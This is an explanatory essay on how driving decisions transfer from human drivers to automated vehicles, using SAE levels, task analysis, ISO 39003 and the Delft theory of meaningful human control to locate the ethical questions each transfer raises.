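# Which driving decisions pass from people to automated vehicles, and the ethical questions each transfer raises

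## What a driver decides and where those decisions can go

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can perform the whole task of driving without a human, at least under set conditions. A driver makes many different decisions during a trip, and automation does not move them all to the same place. Software makes some of them, engineers settle others long before the trip begins, and a taxi company's dispatch centre makes a few. Some return to a person in the car, occasionally at short notice.

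A handover point is any place where a decision passes from a human driver to someone or something else, or back. Handover points raise three questions. How can people find them when many are invisible from the driver's seat? What ethical question does each transfer raise? And who should update the list of ethical considerations (the written record of the transferred decisions, the ethical questions and the answers) from a vehicle's first design until it is withdrawn from the road?

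### One trip, many decisions

A woman drives her father to a hospital appointment. Before starting the engine, she has decided to drive rather than call a taxi, to leave at half past eight, and to take the ring road instead of the street past the primary school. On the way, she comes up behind a cyclist and judges whether there is room to pass and how much space to leave. She waves a bus out. Near the hospital, a wheelie bin rolls into the road and she brakes hard without thinking.

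In 1985 the psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels that researchers and engineers still use. Salvucci (2006), in *Modeling Driver Behavior*, used them in work on modelling how people drive. Strategic decisions are about whether to make a trip, when, and by which route. Tactical decisions concern manoeuvres in traffic, such as whether to overtake, when to change lanes and what speed suits a crowded street. Operational decisions are split-second adjustments of steering and brakes, most of them made without conscious thought. Decisions at one level affect those at another. How hard the woman must brake for the bin depends on the speed she had chosen, and because she took the ring road, she did not have to make any judgements about children outside the school.

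SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) groups the tactical and operational levels together as the dynamic driving task. This task covers steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and recognising what is on it, responding to what appears, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn, signals and gestures. The wave to the bus driver is therefore part of the task, and the designers of an automated driving system (ADS) have to find a substitute for it. The task does not include choosing the destination, route or departure time.

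The other basic term is the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds, area and time of day for which the manufacturer designed the system. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle for use only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. If there is fog on the morning of the appointment, the woman decides whether to drive. With an ADS, the manufacturer has already made most of that judgement by fixing the domain, and the software applies it. SAE describes a feature that needs clear lane lines. It can continue over a short faded stretch using its map and the car in front, but if the lines stay faint for longer than a limit that somebody had to set, it issues a request for a person to take over.

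### Who decides at each SAE level

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels according to which parts of the dynamic driving task the system performs, whether it can work only in a limited domain, and who responds when it cannot continue. SAE calls this response the fallback. It often ends in a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Domain |
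|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person who must be ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Anywhere a typically skilled driver could go |

At Level 0 the driver decides everything. At Level 1 a feature such as adaptive cruise control keeps the car's distance from the one ahead while the driver steers, and at Level 2 the system handles both steering and speed. At both levels the driver still decides when to switch the feature on, and must watch for hazards such as cyclists and correct the system if it responds badly. In *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, a review of research on partly automated cars, Banks, Shaw and Large describe this change as a move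 from active operation to passive monitoring. They also relay a warning that drivers could end up fully accountable while having no control.

Level 3 is the first level at which the system takes over the whole dynamic driving task. In a traffic jam on the ring road, it would choose the gap, the speed and the response to a car cutting in, and the woman would not have to watch. The system also determines when it is nearing the edge of its domain and alerts her. SAE expects it to keep driving for at least several seconds while she takes over. She then decides whether and where the car should stop.

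At Level 4, that decision also passes to the system. If a component fails, the system can pull on to the hard shoulder by itself, and everyone aboard is a passenger. A passenger who wants to drive may have to wait. In SAE's example, the car is in a tight bend, and the system may keep driving until the person is steering properly. Level 5 removes the limits on where and in what conditions the system can drive. The woman would still name the hospital as the destination, but she would do none of the driving.

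A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the car, so a single trip can involve several levels. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what the feature is meant to do. The level therefore describes the role a person should play, and a driver who ignores the road at Level 1 is still the driver under SAE's scheme. The latest edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) replaced short labels such as "conditional driving automation" with phrases that describe the human's role, though SAE notes that these phrases are not the definitions of the levels. The phrase for Level 3 is "human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction".

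The SAE levels do not capture every decision that passes from driver to car. Automatic emergency braking can briefly take the braking decision from a driver, but a car with no other automation stays at Level 0 because SAE counts only sustained driving. Strategic decisions do not affect the level at all. SAE meant the scale to describe how driving work is divided, not to judge which divisions are acceptable.

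The automated vehicles in public service in late 2026 are mainly Level 4 taxis. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries passengers in several American cities with no one at the wheel, and Baidu and Pony.ai run similar services in China. Each service works only inside a set area, so none qualifies as Level 5. PlusAI is aiming for commercial use of factory-built Level 4 lorries in 2027, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. Private buyers mostly get driver support. Walford reported in November that Mercedes-Benz is bringing a point-to-point assistance system to the United States, with early access in some Californian cities from December. A car with such a system may steer from one address to another, but the person behind the wheel remains its driver.

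### Two kinds of handover

Suppose the woman's car has a Level 3 feature for the ring road. She presses a button and the system takes over. Ten minutes later, near her exit, it alerts her and she drives again. Each change is a transition of control, in which the driving task passes between person and system during a journey. Bellet, Cunneen and colleagues (2019), in *From semi to fully autonomous vehicles*, treat such transitions as raising questions of design, liability and ethics together. A driver can hand over on purpose, or a system can step in because its sensors indicate that the driver has made a mistake or is unfit to drive. According to Bellet and colleagues, German law requires a highly automated car to record the time and position of each change of control, so an investigator can look up whether the person or the system was driving when a crash happened.

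Nobody pressed a button to hand the car the decision about how much space to leave when passing a cyclist. Engineers wrote the figure, or a training process produced it, before the car reached the road, and it applies to every car with that software. In a design-time transfer like this one, the people who design or train the system settle in advance a decision that drivers used to make on the road. A log of control changes doesn't record this kind of transfer. A software update can also change the distance overnight for the whole fleet. For this reason, the UK Government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) sets out its advisers' recommendation that regulators define which changes in a vehicle's performance need fresh authorisation before a company releases them.

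Both kinds are involved when the woman presses her button. She hands over the driving for ten minutes and puts into effect a set of decisions that other people made years earlier and that she has probably never seen. Someone who looked for handover points only at the button would miss nearly all of them.

### Who can receive a decision

If the father instead makes the trip alone in a driverless taxi, he is a passenger and makes only a few of the decisions his daughter used to make: where to go, roughly when, and in some vehicles whether to stop early. SAE mentions an emergency lever for stopping early. If he pulls it, the taxi will stop, but the system chooses where.

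In a ride-hailing fleet, his family no longer chooses the route. SAE International notes that the operator may automate timing and route planning to suit its own purposes, and in some services even the choice of destination. His daughter avoided the school because she did not like driving past it at that hour, but a fleet operator may send the taxi that way to save four minutes.

When the taxi reaches the cyclist, the software decides when to pull out and what path to follow, but only in the sense that it computes an output from rules and trained parameters. Its designers chose those rules and parameters, along with the sensors, the operating domain, the safety margins and the material from which the system learns. The technology primer in *A Blueprint for Improving Automated Driving System Safety* (D'Agostino, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes one method, imitation learning, which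 uses human driving as the guide. A team that uses it has to decide whose driving to copy. If the drivers in its data habitually squeeze past cyclists, the software may learn to do the same, so the choice of data is also a decision about how to treat cyclists, even if no one on the team discussed it.

Further on, unannounced roadworks block the lane and the taxi stops. A control-room worker sends it a new path around them. This is remote assistance, in which a person advises or authorises but the ADS still does the driving. Steering the vehicle from a distance is remote driving, which SAE does not count as automation. In another of SAE's examples, the vehicle stops before an object that looks too big to drive over. The assistant sees through the vehicle's cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. Several parties share even this small decision. The software stopped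 the taxi, and the assistant judged the bag harmless. By choosing how many assistants to employ, the operator had already decided roughly how long the father would wait.

Lawmakers and regulators are the easiest to overlook among those who take over a driver's decisions, because they already set the rules for human drivers. Those rules leave a good deal to a driver's judgement, but for an automated vehicle someone has to turn "leave plenty of room" into a number or a test. The British advisers wanted regulators to publish guidance on how the road rules apply to self-driving vehicles. More binding rules have followed elsewhere. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported in June on the first global technical regulation for automated driving systems, and its *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported in August that China had released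 a mandatory national safety standard. Manufacturers have less to decide when such rules specify a vehicle's behaviour more precisely.

A decision can also return to someone in the car, such as the "user-in-charge" in British law, who need not watch the road but may have to take over driving.

### From reflex to policy

If the woman in the wheelie bin example had swerved instead of braking and hit the cyclist, people would have asked whether she was speeding or looking at her phone. Few would have asked why she preferred hitting a cyclist to hitting a bin, because she would not have had time to form a preference in half a second. ISO's *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), a guidance standard on the ethics of automated vehicles, puts the word "decisions" in quotation marks when describing such reactions, because drivers often lack the time for a reasoned choice.

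An engineer who specifies how a vehicle should respond to an obstacle has months to consult colleagues, run simulations and ask cyclists what they think. If her specification sends vehicles towards the cycle lane, it is fair to ask her why, because she does not have the driver's excuse of having had no time to think.

Repeating a decision across a fleet also changes what is being decided. Suppose that passing a cyclist at a certain distance carries a one-in-a-million chance of contact. A person who passes ten cyclists a day would expect one contact in about 270 years, and can reasonably think of the habit as safe. A fleet of 2,000 taxis, each also passing ten cyclists a day, makes 7.3 million passes a year, so its designers should expect about seven contacts annually at the same distance. Two thousand human drivers with the same habit would do as much harm, but each would be choosing only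 the small risk from their own driving. The design team is choosing something close to seven contacts a year, and can reduce that number for every vehicle at once by widening the gap. A wider gap means longer waits behind cyclists or taxis moving nearer to oncoming traffic, so the team is also deciding who bears the risk.

The state licenses human drivers as competent and holds them to account. The UK Government paper argues that the organisations that develop and deploy self-driving vehicles need to be answerable in a similar way. It asks companies to design their vehicles so that someone can explain the key decisions leading up to a collision or near miss, an explanation no one could expect from a driver who reacted by reflex.

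The contrast between drivers and engineers is less sharp than this suggests. Drivers also set policies for themselves, as when they resolve to keep a long gap or to drive home tired. Engineers deliberate about types of situation rather than a particular bin on a particular street, and they may not use the time they have to think. A default can end up in a vehicle because a deadline was close. D'Agostino and colleagues also point to widespread concern that deep learning, the method behind much of an ADS, is opaque. Where it shapes a vehicle's behaviour, there may be no written rule for anyone to defend. The people who chose the training data and approved the release can still explain those choices, but they may be unable to explain why a particular taxi went left one morning.

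## Finding transferred decisions by breaking driving into parts

Engineers have to divide driving into parts before they can automate it. One team works on the sensors, another on recognising what the sensors pick up, and another on planning a path, and each has to know where its job ends. The same division can help identify which decisions have passed from the driver to the vehicle. An analyst can list everything a driver does, mark each task the system now does, and ask what ethical question each transfer raises.

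Working through a list of driving tasks is dull, but it brings up routine decisions that people might otherwise miss, such as how fast to pass a parked van beside a crossing. A city taxi may do that dozens of times a day, yet few people would mention it if asked about the ethical problems of self-driving cars. Most would probably describe a crash in which the car has to choose a victim. Each task on the list is also built by a particular team, so there is someone to ask about it. Outsiders can check the list too, and a bus driver could point out that it has no entry for letting a bus out.

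### Listing what a driver does

An early list of this kind came from driver education. In 1970 McKnight and Adams analysed driving for the US Department of Transportation to establish what driving courses should teach. Three decades later, Walker, Stanton and Young (2001), in *Hierarchical task analysis of driving*, observed that researchers still cited the 1970 work as the only systematic and exhaustive analysis of the task. They found it useful but thought its teaching purpose severely limited its value for research. Carmakers were about to automate many of a driver's functions, yet very little was known about how the driving task was structured.

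Hierarchical task analysis, the method they applied, dates from the 1960s. Its inventors wanted to study work in places such as steel and petrochemical plants, where timing a worker's visible movements revealed little because much of the job was mental. The analyst splits a goal into sub-goals and keeps splitting until the pieces are small enough to be useful. Each goal also has a plan, which sets the order of the sub-goals and the conditions for doing them. *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, a guide from the American health-research agency AHRQ, gives typical forms for a plan, such as doing A, then B, then C, or doing either A or both B and C.

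Suppose the woman driving her father to hospital approaches a zebra crossing where a parked van hides the pavement. Her goal is to get past without hurting anyone. She has to look for people on or near the crossing, judge whether someone could be behind the van, choose a speed, show anyone waiting what she intends to do, and stop if a person steps out. Her plan might be to keep looking throughout, slow down enough to stop for someone coming round the van if it blocks her view, stop if someone appears, and otherwise carry on.

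Most of the ethical questions are in the conditions of the plan, such as how much of the pavement the van must hide before the car slows, and how likely it must be that a shape is a person. The sub-goals alone raise few questions, because they show only that the system now looks and brakes instead of the driver. The woman never puts a figure on either condition, but for an automated vehicle both are design-time transfers, so somebody has to settle them.

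AHRQ warns that the method is mainly descriptive, seldom leads directly to a design solution, and takes a long time for a large task. The first two limits are tolerable when listing ethical considerations, because the aim at this stage is to find the decisions, not to settle them. The time required is a bigger problem, because crossings alone come in many layouts, and a tired analyst may stop splitting a goal one step before reaching an ethically interesting choice.

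Analysts also have to decide how to divide driving into parts. *How to Drive* (2024) reviews several schemes. Donges divides driving into navigation, guidance and stabilisation, which is close to Michon's three levels. Bubb separates primary, secondary and tertiary tasks, which are roughly moving the car, supporting jobs such as signalling, and using comfort features such as the radio. The wave to the bus driver would be easier to miss with Donges's scheme than with Bubb's, where it fits next to the indicators. *How to Drive* itself describes human, remote and automated driving in terms of the same abilities, so an analyst tracing transfers can follow one ability, such as seeing past the van, from a driver to software or to a remote driver without starting a new list.

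### Counting the items

In *Working towards a Meaningful Transition of Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, Heikoop and Hagenzieker (2018) tried to count what a driver still has to do at each SAE level. Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) published a revised count in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*. Both counts start from a newly licensed European driver and sort what that driver needs into skills, rules and knowledge. Skills are actions done without conscious attention, rules are procedures the driver recalls and follows, and knowledge is what the driver falls back on in unfamiliar situations.

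For a car with no automation, Heikoop and colleagues identified 128 skills, 254 rules and 65 knowledge-based behaviours. They took the skills from a European working group on driving tests, the rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and the knowledge-based behaviours largely from material on advanced driving courses. At Level 2, the driver still needs 114 of the skills and 250 of the rules. At Level 3, these can fall to 43 skills and 66 rules while the system is driving.

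Heikoop and Hagenzieker trace these totals to particular articles of the convention, and this detail is more useful than the totals. A lane-centring system has to follow the rule on a vehicle's position in its lane, and adaptive cruise control has to follow the rules on speed limits and on the gap to the car in front. At Level 3, the rules on overtaking, priority and vulnerable road users also pass to the system, while the rules on loading and registering the car stay with the human. Three rules on what to do after a crash also apply to the human. A driverless taxi travelling empty has no human aboard to follow them, so an analyst working through the convention would see the need to decide who checks on an injured cyclist, which is easy to overlook.

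The totals are a poor measure of how much responsibility has moved. Checking the oil counts as one skill and merging into traffic as only a few, though a mistake in merging can kill someone. Heikoop and Hagenzieker concede that some behaviours may deserve more weight than others, that nobody has tested their framework empirically, and that the figures for the higher levels are speculative.

### Four stages inside one decision

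A system can do part of a driving task, such as watching for pedestrians, and leave the rest to a person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits such work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A night-vision display gathers information and leaves the other stages to the driver. A collision warning also analyses the information. A navigation device that offers three routes automates part of the choice, and automatic emergency braking automates all four stages.

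The stages help locate responsibility. Suppose a taxi hits a child who came out from behind the van. The cameras may have been mounted too low to see over the bonnet of another parked car. The software may have had a clear image but classed the child as a bollard. It may have recognised her and kept going because of a badly chosen rule, or the brakes may have responded late. Each explanation points to a different team and a different decision somebody made before the trip.

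Parasuraman and colleagues built the model to help designers decide what to automate, and by how much. They recommend judging automation mainly by its effect on the people who remain involved, including their mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be. For a driverless taxi, the people involved include remote assistants, who may check a request less carefully after approving thirty sensible ones in a row.

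### ISO's layers and driving policies

ISO's ethics standard, numbered 39003, divides the work more finely, into six layers. The van shows how they differ.

Information access concerns whether the information is available at all. No camera on the taxi, however good, can see a child behind the van, though a sensor on a lamp post might. Information reception concerns whether the vehicle can capture what is available. It can fail if rain covers the lens just as the child steps into view. In information processing, the system classifies the shape as a child, and in situational understanding it works out that she is heading for the crossing and has not noticed the taxi. The behavioural decision is the choice to slow, stop or continue, and in the action layer the vehicle carries out that choice.

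ISO says that the standard focuses primarily on "Layer 4", the behavioural decision, which is fifth in the list because the numbering evidently starts at zero. Placing the ethics there makes sense if the aim is to compare vehicles with different technology, because every vehicle has to do something at the crossing. But it can also lead readers to overlook ethical choices made in earlier layers. If engineers accepted a sensor layout that misses small children close to parked vehicles, a rule about how to behave around children will not protect a child the sensors miss. The layers may also be hard to separate in a system that has learned to go from images to steering in one step.

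For the behavioural decision, ISO offers a framework of four elements:

- Purpose is the overall goal, and a designer can test a proposed decision by asking whether it would increase road safety.
- Values are what matters to people everywhere. ISO recommends universal values of the kind the United Nations has adopted, such as human dignity.
- Principles mark the boundary between good and bad decisions and direct attention to particular concerns, including fairness to other road users.
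- Process covers governance and daily operations, the activities that bring the other three into development.

At the crossing, road safety gives the team a reason to slow the vehicle down, and dignity gives it a reason to care equally about a child and a man with a walking frame. Fairness might lead someone to ask why people on foot should bear most of the risk of a faster trip. These principles don't determine a specific speed. ISO helpfully distinguishes driving behaviour, which designers specify and program, from conduct, which is what then happens on the road. A team may have specified a cautious approach to hidden pavements and still have a fleet that alarms pedestrians, so it would need evidence of both behaviour and conduct.

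The part of the standard that most directly helps to list handover points is its set of driving action policies, which are general rules for how a vehicle should act in a type of situation. The 2022 draft called them "driving rules". The first heading is "need versus desire". It comes before the heading for a vehicle "once on the road space", so it seems to concern why the vehicle is travelling. Later headings cover behaviour in a lane, including braking, changing lanes, the presence of other people, particular types of road, resolving conflicts and negotiating. Others cover vehicles that cannot function as intended, yielding to emergency vehicles, protecting other road users, and unavoidable collisions.

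Many of these are everyday matters. When two cars meet on a street with room for one, a driver flashes the headlights or reverses to settle who goes first. Under "negotiations", a design team has to ask whether its vehicle should always give way. If it does, impatient drivers may learn to push in, and its passengers will wait. If it never does, other drivers will always have to yield to it. Breakdowns raise a different question, because a vehicle that stops at once may protect its passengers from a failing steering system but block an ambulance.

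ISO also includes a framework for cases where rules conflict with circumstances, with headings for exceptions, violations, deviations and breakdowns. A team that wrote "never cross the solid line" would need an exception for a lorry broken down in the lane, and would have to decide whether the software or a remote assistant can authorise it.

### What the standard leaves open

ISO limits the standard to vehicles operating at Level 5, so it does not formally cover the Level 4 taxis now in service. A taxi company could still use most of the headings, but it would have to add the decisions that arise only because its vehicles have operating limits, such as what to do with passengers when fog closes the operating area.

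The standard also prescribes no technical method and gives no guidance on desired outcomes. ISO describes it as a set of "protocol guidelines" against which a company can choose to certify itself. In *Case Study 3*, Dorn, a Cranfield University researcher who joined the committee, recounts how it produced nine working drafts between October 2019 and January 2022. She lists "possible outcomes of those decisions" among the things the standard aimed to address. This may be consistent with the published text, since describing possible outcomes is different from recommending one. The standard still leaves a great deal to the manufacturer. One company might have its cars slow to a crawl beside parked vans and another might let them pass at the speed limit, and in principle both could declare that they had addressed the question. Dorn expects such declarations to reassure buyers and the public,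 but they would be more reassured if the companies also published their answers.

There are good reasons to pose questions without prescribing answers. A worldwide body would struggle to set one acceptable speed for passing a van in both Stockholm and Jakarta, and engineers can use a question long before a committee could agree on the answer. But a company that has addressed every heading has shown only that it considered them.

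*Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021) is a checklist of 155 main questions for developers of Level 3 and 4 systems. It was drawn from the EU-funded L3Pilot project and is supported by EUCAR, the European car industry's research council. The questions cover passenger cars, mainly on motorways and when parking, from the first definition of a function to the period after production starts. Developers can answer "no" to a question, but the checklist is meant to make them consider each issue and record what they decided and why. A list of ethical considerations should do something similar.

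Only three of the 155 questions fall under the code's ethics topic. They cover whether the developers follow all relevant laws, whether their research and development follow national ethical standards, with the protection of human life paramount, and whether the function achieves a positive risk balance, meaning less harm than human driving. Cao and colleagues point out that a company has to answer the last question before launch, when no accident record exists, so the answer depends on simulation and other forecasts with considerable uncertainty.

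A positive balance is a sensible minimum, but the total may not show who benefits. A system could prevent enough motorway collisions to reduce overall harm, even if it recognises wheelchair users later than a careful driver would. Several obviously ethical questions also appear outside the code's ethics page. For instance, developers have to consider, under minimal risk manoeuvres, when a failing car should stop in its lane, a choice that affects people in the car behind.

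### The van and the crossing, step by step

The crossing illustrates this method. Daimler und Benz Stiftung's *value based decision making* describes a similar scenario from a driving simulator: parked vehicles hide the roadside, a ball rolls into the road, and an oncoming car limits what the automated vehicle can do. The table uses a simpler case, with a Level 4 taxi and no oncoming traffic.

| Step | The driver's old decision | New holder | Ethical question | Evidence needed |
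|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking | Where to look, and whether to lean forward for a better view | Engineers who choose and place the sensors | Whom can the sensors miss near the van? | Measured sight lines past vans of several sizes, for people of different heights, in daylight, darkness and rain |
| Recognising | Whether the shape by the bumper is a person | The team that selects training images and sets the threshold for a "person" | Does the system recognise some people later than others? | Detection distances for children, adults, wheelchair users and people in dark clothing |
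| Anticipating | Whether someone might be behind the van | The team that decides what the software assumes about hidden areas | How much care does the taxi owe to someone who may not be there? | Counts of how often, and how fast, people emerge at similar crossings |
| Choosing a speed | How far to slow down | Engineers who set the speed policy, within the law | How much delay should passengers accept to lower the risk to people on foot? | Stopping distances for this vehicle, with simulations and track tests at several speeds |
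| Communicating | Whether to wave, nod or simply stop | Designers of the taxi's lights and its manner of slowing | Could a signal draw someone into the path of another car? | Trials with pedestrians, including children and blind people |
| Braking | How hard to brake, usually without thinking | Engineers who tune the brakes | How should the taxi weigh the person ahead against a motorcyclist close behind? | Braking delay and force on wet and dry roads, and data on following distances |
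| Moving off | When the crossing is clear enough | Software, or a remote assistant if the taxi gets stuck | How long should a slow walker have before the taxi edges forward? | Crossing times for older and disabled people, and assistants' response times |

Anticipating and choosing a speed are closely connected, and some simple arithmetic shows how an assumption about an empty pavement becomes a decision about risk. Suppose the designers want the taxi to be able to stop for anyone who steps out at least *d* metres ahead. At speed *v*, with a reaction time *t* and a braking deceleration *a*, the taxi needs this much room:

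stopping distance = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

The result must be no greater than *d*. With a reaction time of half a second, firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, and a *d* of 10 metres, the highest speed that satisfies the condition is about 19 miles per hour. On a wet road where the taxi can manage only 4 metres per second squared, it drops to 16. At 30 miles per hour on the dry road, the taxi would need nearly 22 metres and could not stop in time.

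Engineers can measure the reaction time and the braking, but not what *d* ought to be. A person could step out three metres ahead, and a taxi ready for that would have to pass the van at about 8 miles per hour. Slowing from 30 to 19 adds perhaps two seconds at each crossing, which few people would resent. Slowing to 8 beside every parked vehicle in a city would cause a much longer delay, and some drivers stuck behind would overtake dangerously. Whoever picks *d* is deciding which pedestrians the taxi will be able to stop for. The woman in her own car makes that choice too, but she makes it separately at each van, after glancing at the school across the road.

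### The substitution objection

The table has one column for the old holder's decision and another for the new holder, which implies that the work stays the same when the holder changes. Human-factors researchers have argued about that assumption for decades. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that included eleven statements about what people and machines each did better. People were better at improvising and exercising judgement, for example, and machines at routine tasks and quick responses. The list later became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Taken literally, it implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people.

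Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject this way of dividing work. They argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a tally of "who does what" misses its real effects. They would have designers ask of people and automation, "How do we make them get along together?" *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes the tradition that Fitts founded for trying, from the beginning, to make people perform more reliably, like the machines they work with. An analyst who describes a driver in terms of detection range and reaction time may do the same, and overlook that the driver also noticed an old man hesitating and smiled at him.

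The crossing example supports the objection. If the woman has a Level 2 car that brakes for pedestrians, the list would show braking as a decision passed to the system. It would leave out a decision that no driver had to make before, which is how long to wait for the car to react before she brakes herself. Heikoop and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted driving behaviours. Skill-based and rule-based behaviours fell between Level 0 and Level 2, but knowledge-based behaviours rose from 65 to 81. The earlier paper by Heikoop and Hagenzieker explains that the driver now has to coordinate with the system, understand how the work is shared, and know when it is safe to do something else.

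People outside the car adapt as well. If pedestrians learn that driverless taxis always stop, some will probably step out without looking. The design team collected counts of people emerging from behind vans to choose *d*, and those counts would then be out of date.

De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the use of lists. They accept that automation changes human work, often in ways its designers did not expect, but reply that theories of human-machine partnership are hard to test and give no explicit answer on whether to automate a particular function. They also cite Lintern's remark that anyone who wants to engage with engineers cannot abandon function allocation. They show that the 1951 report was less naive than its critics suggest. It warned against assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and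 take over when it broke down, and predicted that pilots who relied on an autopilot might lose skill.

This defence has limits. Fitts himself later called the effort to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou also treat the list as a scientific theory that explains which functions people have already automated. They say its purpose is not to guide engineers' decisions, but an engineer designing a vehicle that can get past a van needs that guidance.

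A better reply is that an inventory of ethical questions has a different purpose from Fitts's list. The inventory records where decisions have gone, while Fitts's list is used to assign each task to the better performer. The analyst can accept everything Dekker and Woods say about changed work and include it by asking, for every transfer, what new work it creates and who has to do it. The table would then gain an entry for the supervising driver's decision about when to step in, another for the remote assistant who has to understand a street from camera images, and perhaps one for the pedestrian trying to work out whether an empty car has detected her. People who favor breaking work into parts have little reason to object, since Parasuraman and colleagues themselves wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

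Operator sequence diagrams can record how the parts interact by showing who holds which information and how it passes between them. *Hands and Feet Free Driving*, by Banks and Stanton, includes one for a car that combines adaptive cruise control, automatic braking and lane keeping. The driver remains in the diagram, monitoring these systems. The arrows between the boxes would prompt an analyst to ask, for instance, how the driver learns that the braking system has detected a pedestrian.

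Dekker and Woods's objection therefore weakens Fitts's way of allocating tasks more than it weakens the search for transferred decisions, though it also means the search cannot finish at a desk. An analyst there can predict that a driver will have to supervise the system, but she is unlikely to foresee every habit that drivers and pedestrians will develop, so she has to watch people using prototypes and then revise the list. Even then, the list will miss some problems because they belong to no single entry. Suppose the woman brakes late because she trusts the car to do it, while the engineers set the automatic brake to act late because they expected her to be watching. Each choice might look reasonable in its own row, and a tester would find the fault only by putting a driver in the car and sending it towards the van.

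## Finding transferred decisions by asking whose reasons the vehicle follows

When a driver and a car each leave the braking to the other, a group of philosophers, psychologists and engineers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands cares more about whether the car did what people had good reason to want than about whether the driver or the car should have braked. The group developed this idea for road vehicles between 2017 and 2021, and Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) bring the results together in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*. They assume that people and institutions, not software, should ultimately control driving in mixed traffic and be morally responsible for it, even when nobody aboard is steering.

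An analyst who takes this view asks why the vehicle does a particular thing and whose reason that is. If the reason used to be the driver's and is now somebody else's, a decision has passed from one to the other.

### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" first became popular in the debate over autonomous weapons. Critics argued that having a person somewhere in the chain of decisions might not prevent mistakes or make clear who was accountable for them. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed a philosophical theory of the concept with two conditions, tracking and tracing.

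Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. These reasons can be immediate intentions, longer-term plans or moral norms, and the system's behaviour has to change when they do. Suppose the father's driverless taxi slows beside the parked van because its engineers want it to be able to stop for a hidden child. Once the van has gone, the taxi should speed up. A taxi that slows there because of a map error might protect the same child but would not be tracking anyone's reasons.

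Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system both understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. An engineer who knows exactly how the taxi treats hidden pavements, but regards every collision as the operator's problem, meets only the first requirement.

In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) compare these conditions with the idea of control in Michon's three levels of driving. On their reading of Michon, a person controls a car to the extent that it responds to that person's plans, manoeuvres or operations. The father would then have some control over his taxi as soon as he named the hospital, even though he doesn't know how it will get there. The software would also count as a controller, though nobody can hold software responsible.

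The Delft theory is stricter about who is in control, but it lets people exercise control from a distance. For example, a road authority has a reason for painting a solid line, and a vehicle that stays on its own side of the line responds to that reason.

### Near and distant reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order reasons by how closely they influence what a vehicle does. Intentions such as braking now or steering left are the closest, plans such as driving home are further away, and laws and a society's values are the furthest. Distant reasons tend to be more complex, and they affect the vehicle only through nearer ones. A plan to drive home, for example, affects it through intentions to turn or change speed. A reason's place in the order doesn't depend on how many seconds the vehicle takes to respond. If someone on Earth steered a vehicle on Mars away from a crater, it would respond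 about 14 minutes late, but the wish to avoid the crater would still be the nearest reason for the swerve.

Drivers and passengers typically hold the nearer reasons, while governments hold distant ones and express them through law. A person can also have a plan without any of the smaller intentions that carry it out, as bus passengers do.

An analyst can use the scale by repeatedly asking "why?" The taxi drives past the school because its route goes that way, and it follows that route because the fleet operator wants to save time. The woman's reason for avoiding that street no longer appears in the answers. A list limited to the dynamic driving task would omit this change.

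The scale can also reveal decisions that no driver used to make. In 2016 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit a lorry crossing its path, and the Tesla's driver died. As Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out, the car responded to his near intentions, and would have slowed if he had braked in time. He also intended to arrive safely, but the car did not respond to that intention. It failed to detect the lorry, and when he did not react to repeated warnings, it did not gradually slow down and stop in the emergency lane. Somebody had to decide what a car should do when its supervising driver does not react to its warnings, a question that does not arise in a car with no automation.

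### Scoring one role

A responsibility gap is a situation in which something bad happens and it is unclear who should have prevented it or who is responsible. To find such gaps, Santoni de Sio and colleagues use a table called the evaluation cascade. It has four aspects:

- A: whether someone or something exerts operational control, meaning the moment-to-moment steering and braking.
- B: how far a human is involved.
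- C: how well that human can understand and use the system.
- D: how well that human understands their moral responsibility for it.

Assessors give each candidate a score on a six-point scale, reported out of 5. For each aspect they take the highest score any candidate achieved. They then compare it with the result carried down from the aspect above and keep the lower of the two. If *s* is a candidate's score and *R* the running result, the rule for aspect *k* is:

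*R*ₖ = min(*R*ₖ₋₁, highest *s*ₖ)

The result at D is the final score. Santoni de Sio and colleagues give the example of a car that either a person or the system can drive. It scored 5 for operational control and 4 for human involvement, but 2 for each of the last two aspects, so its final score was 2 out of 5.

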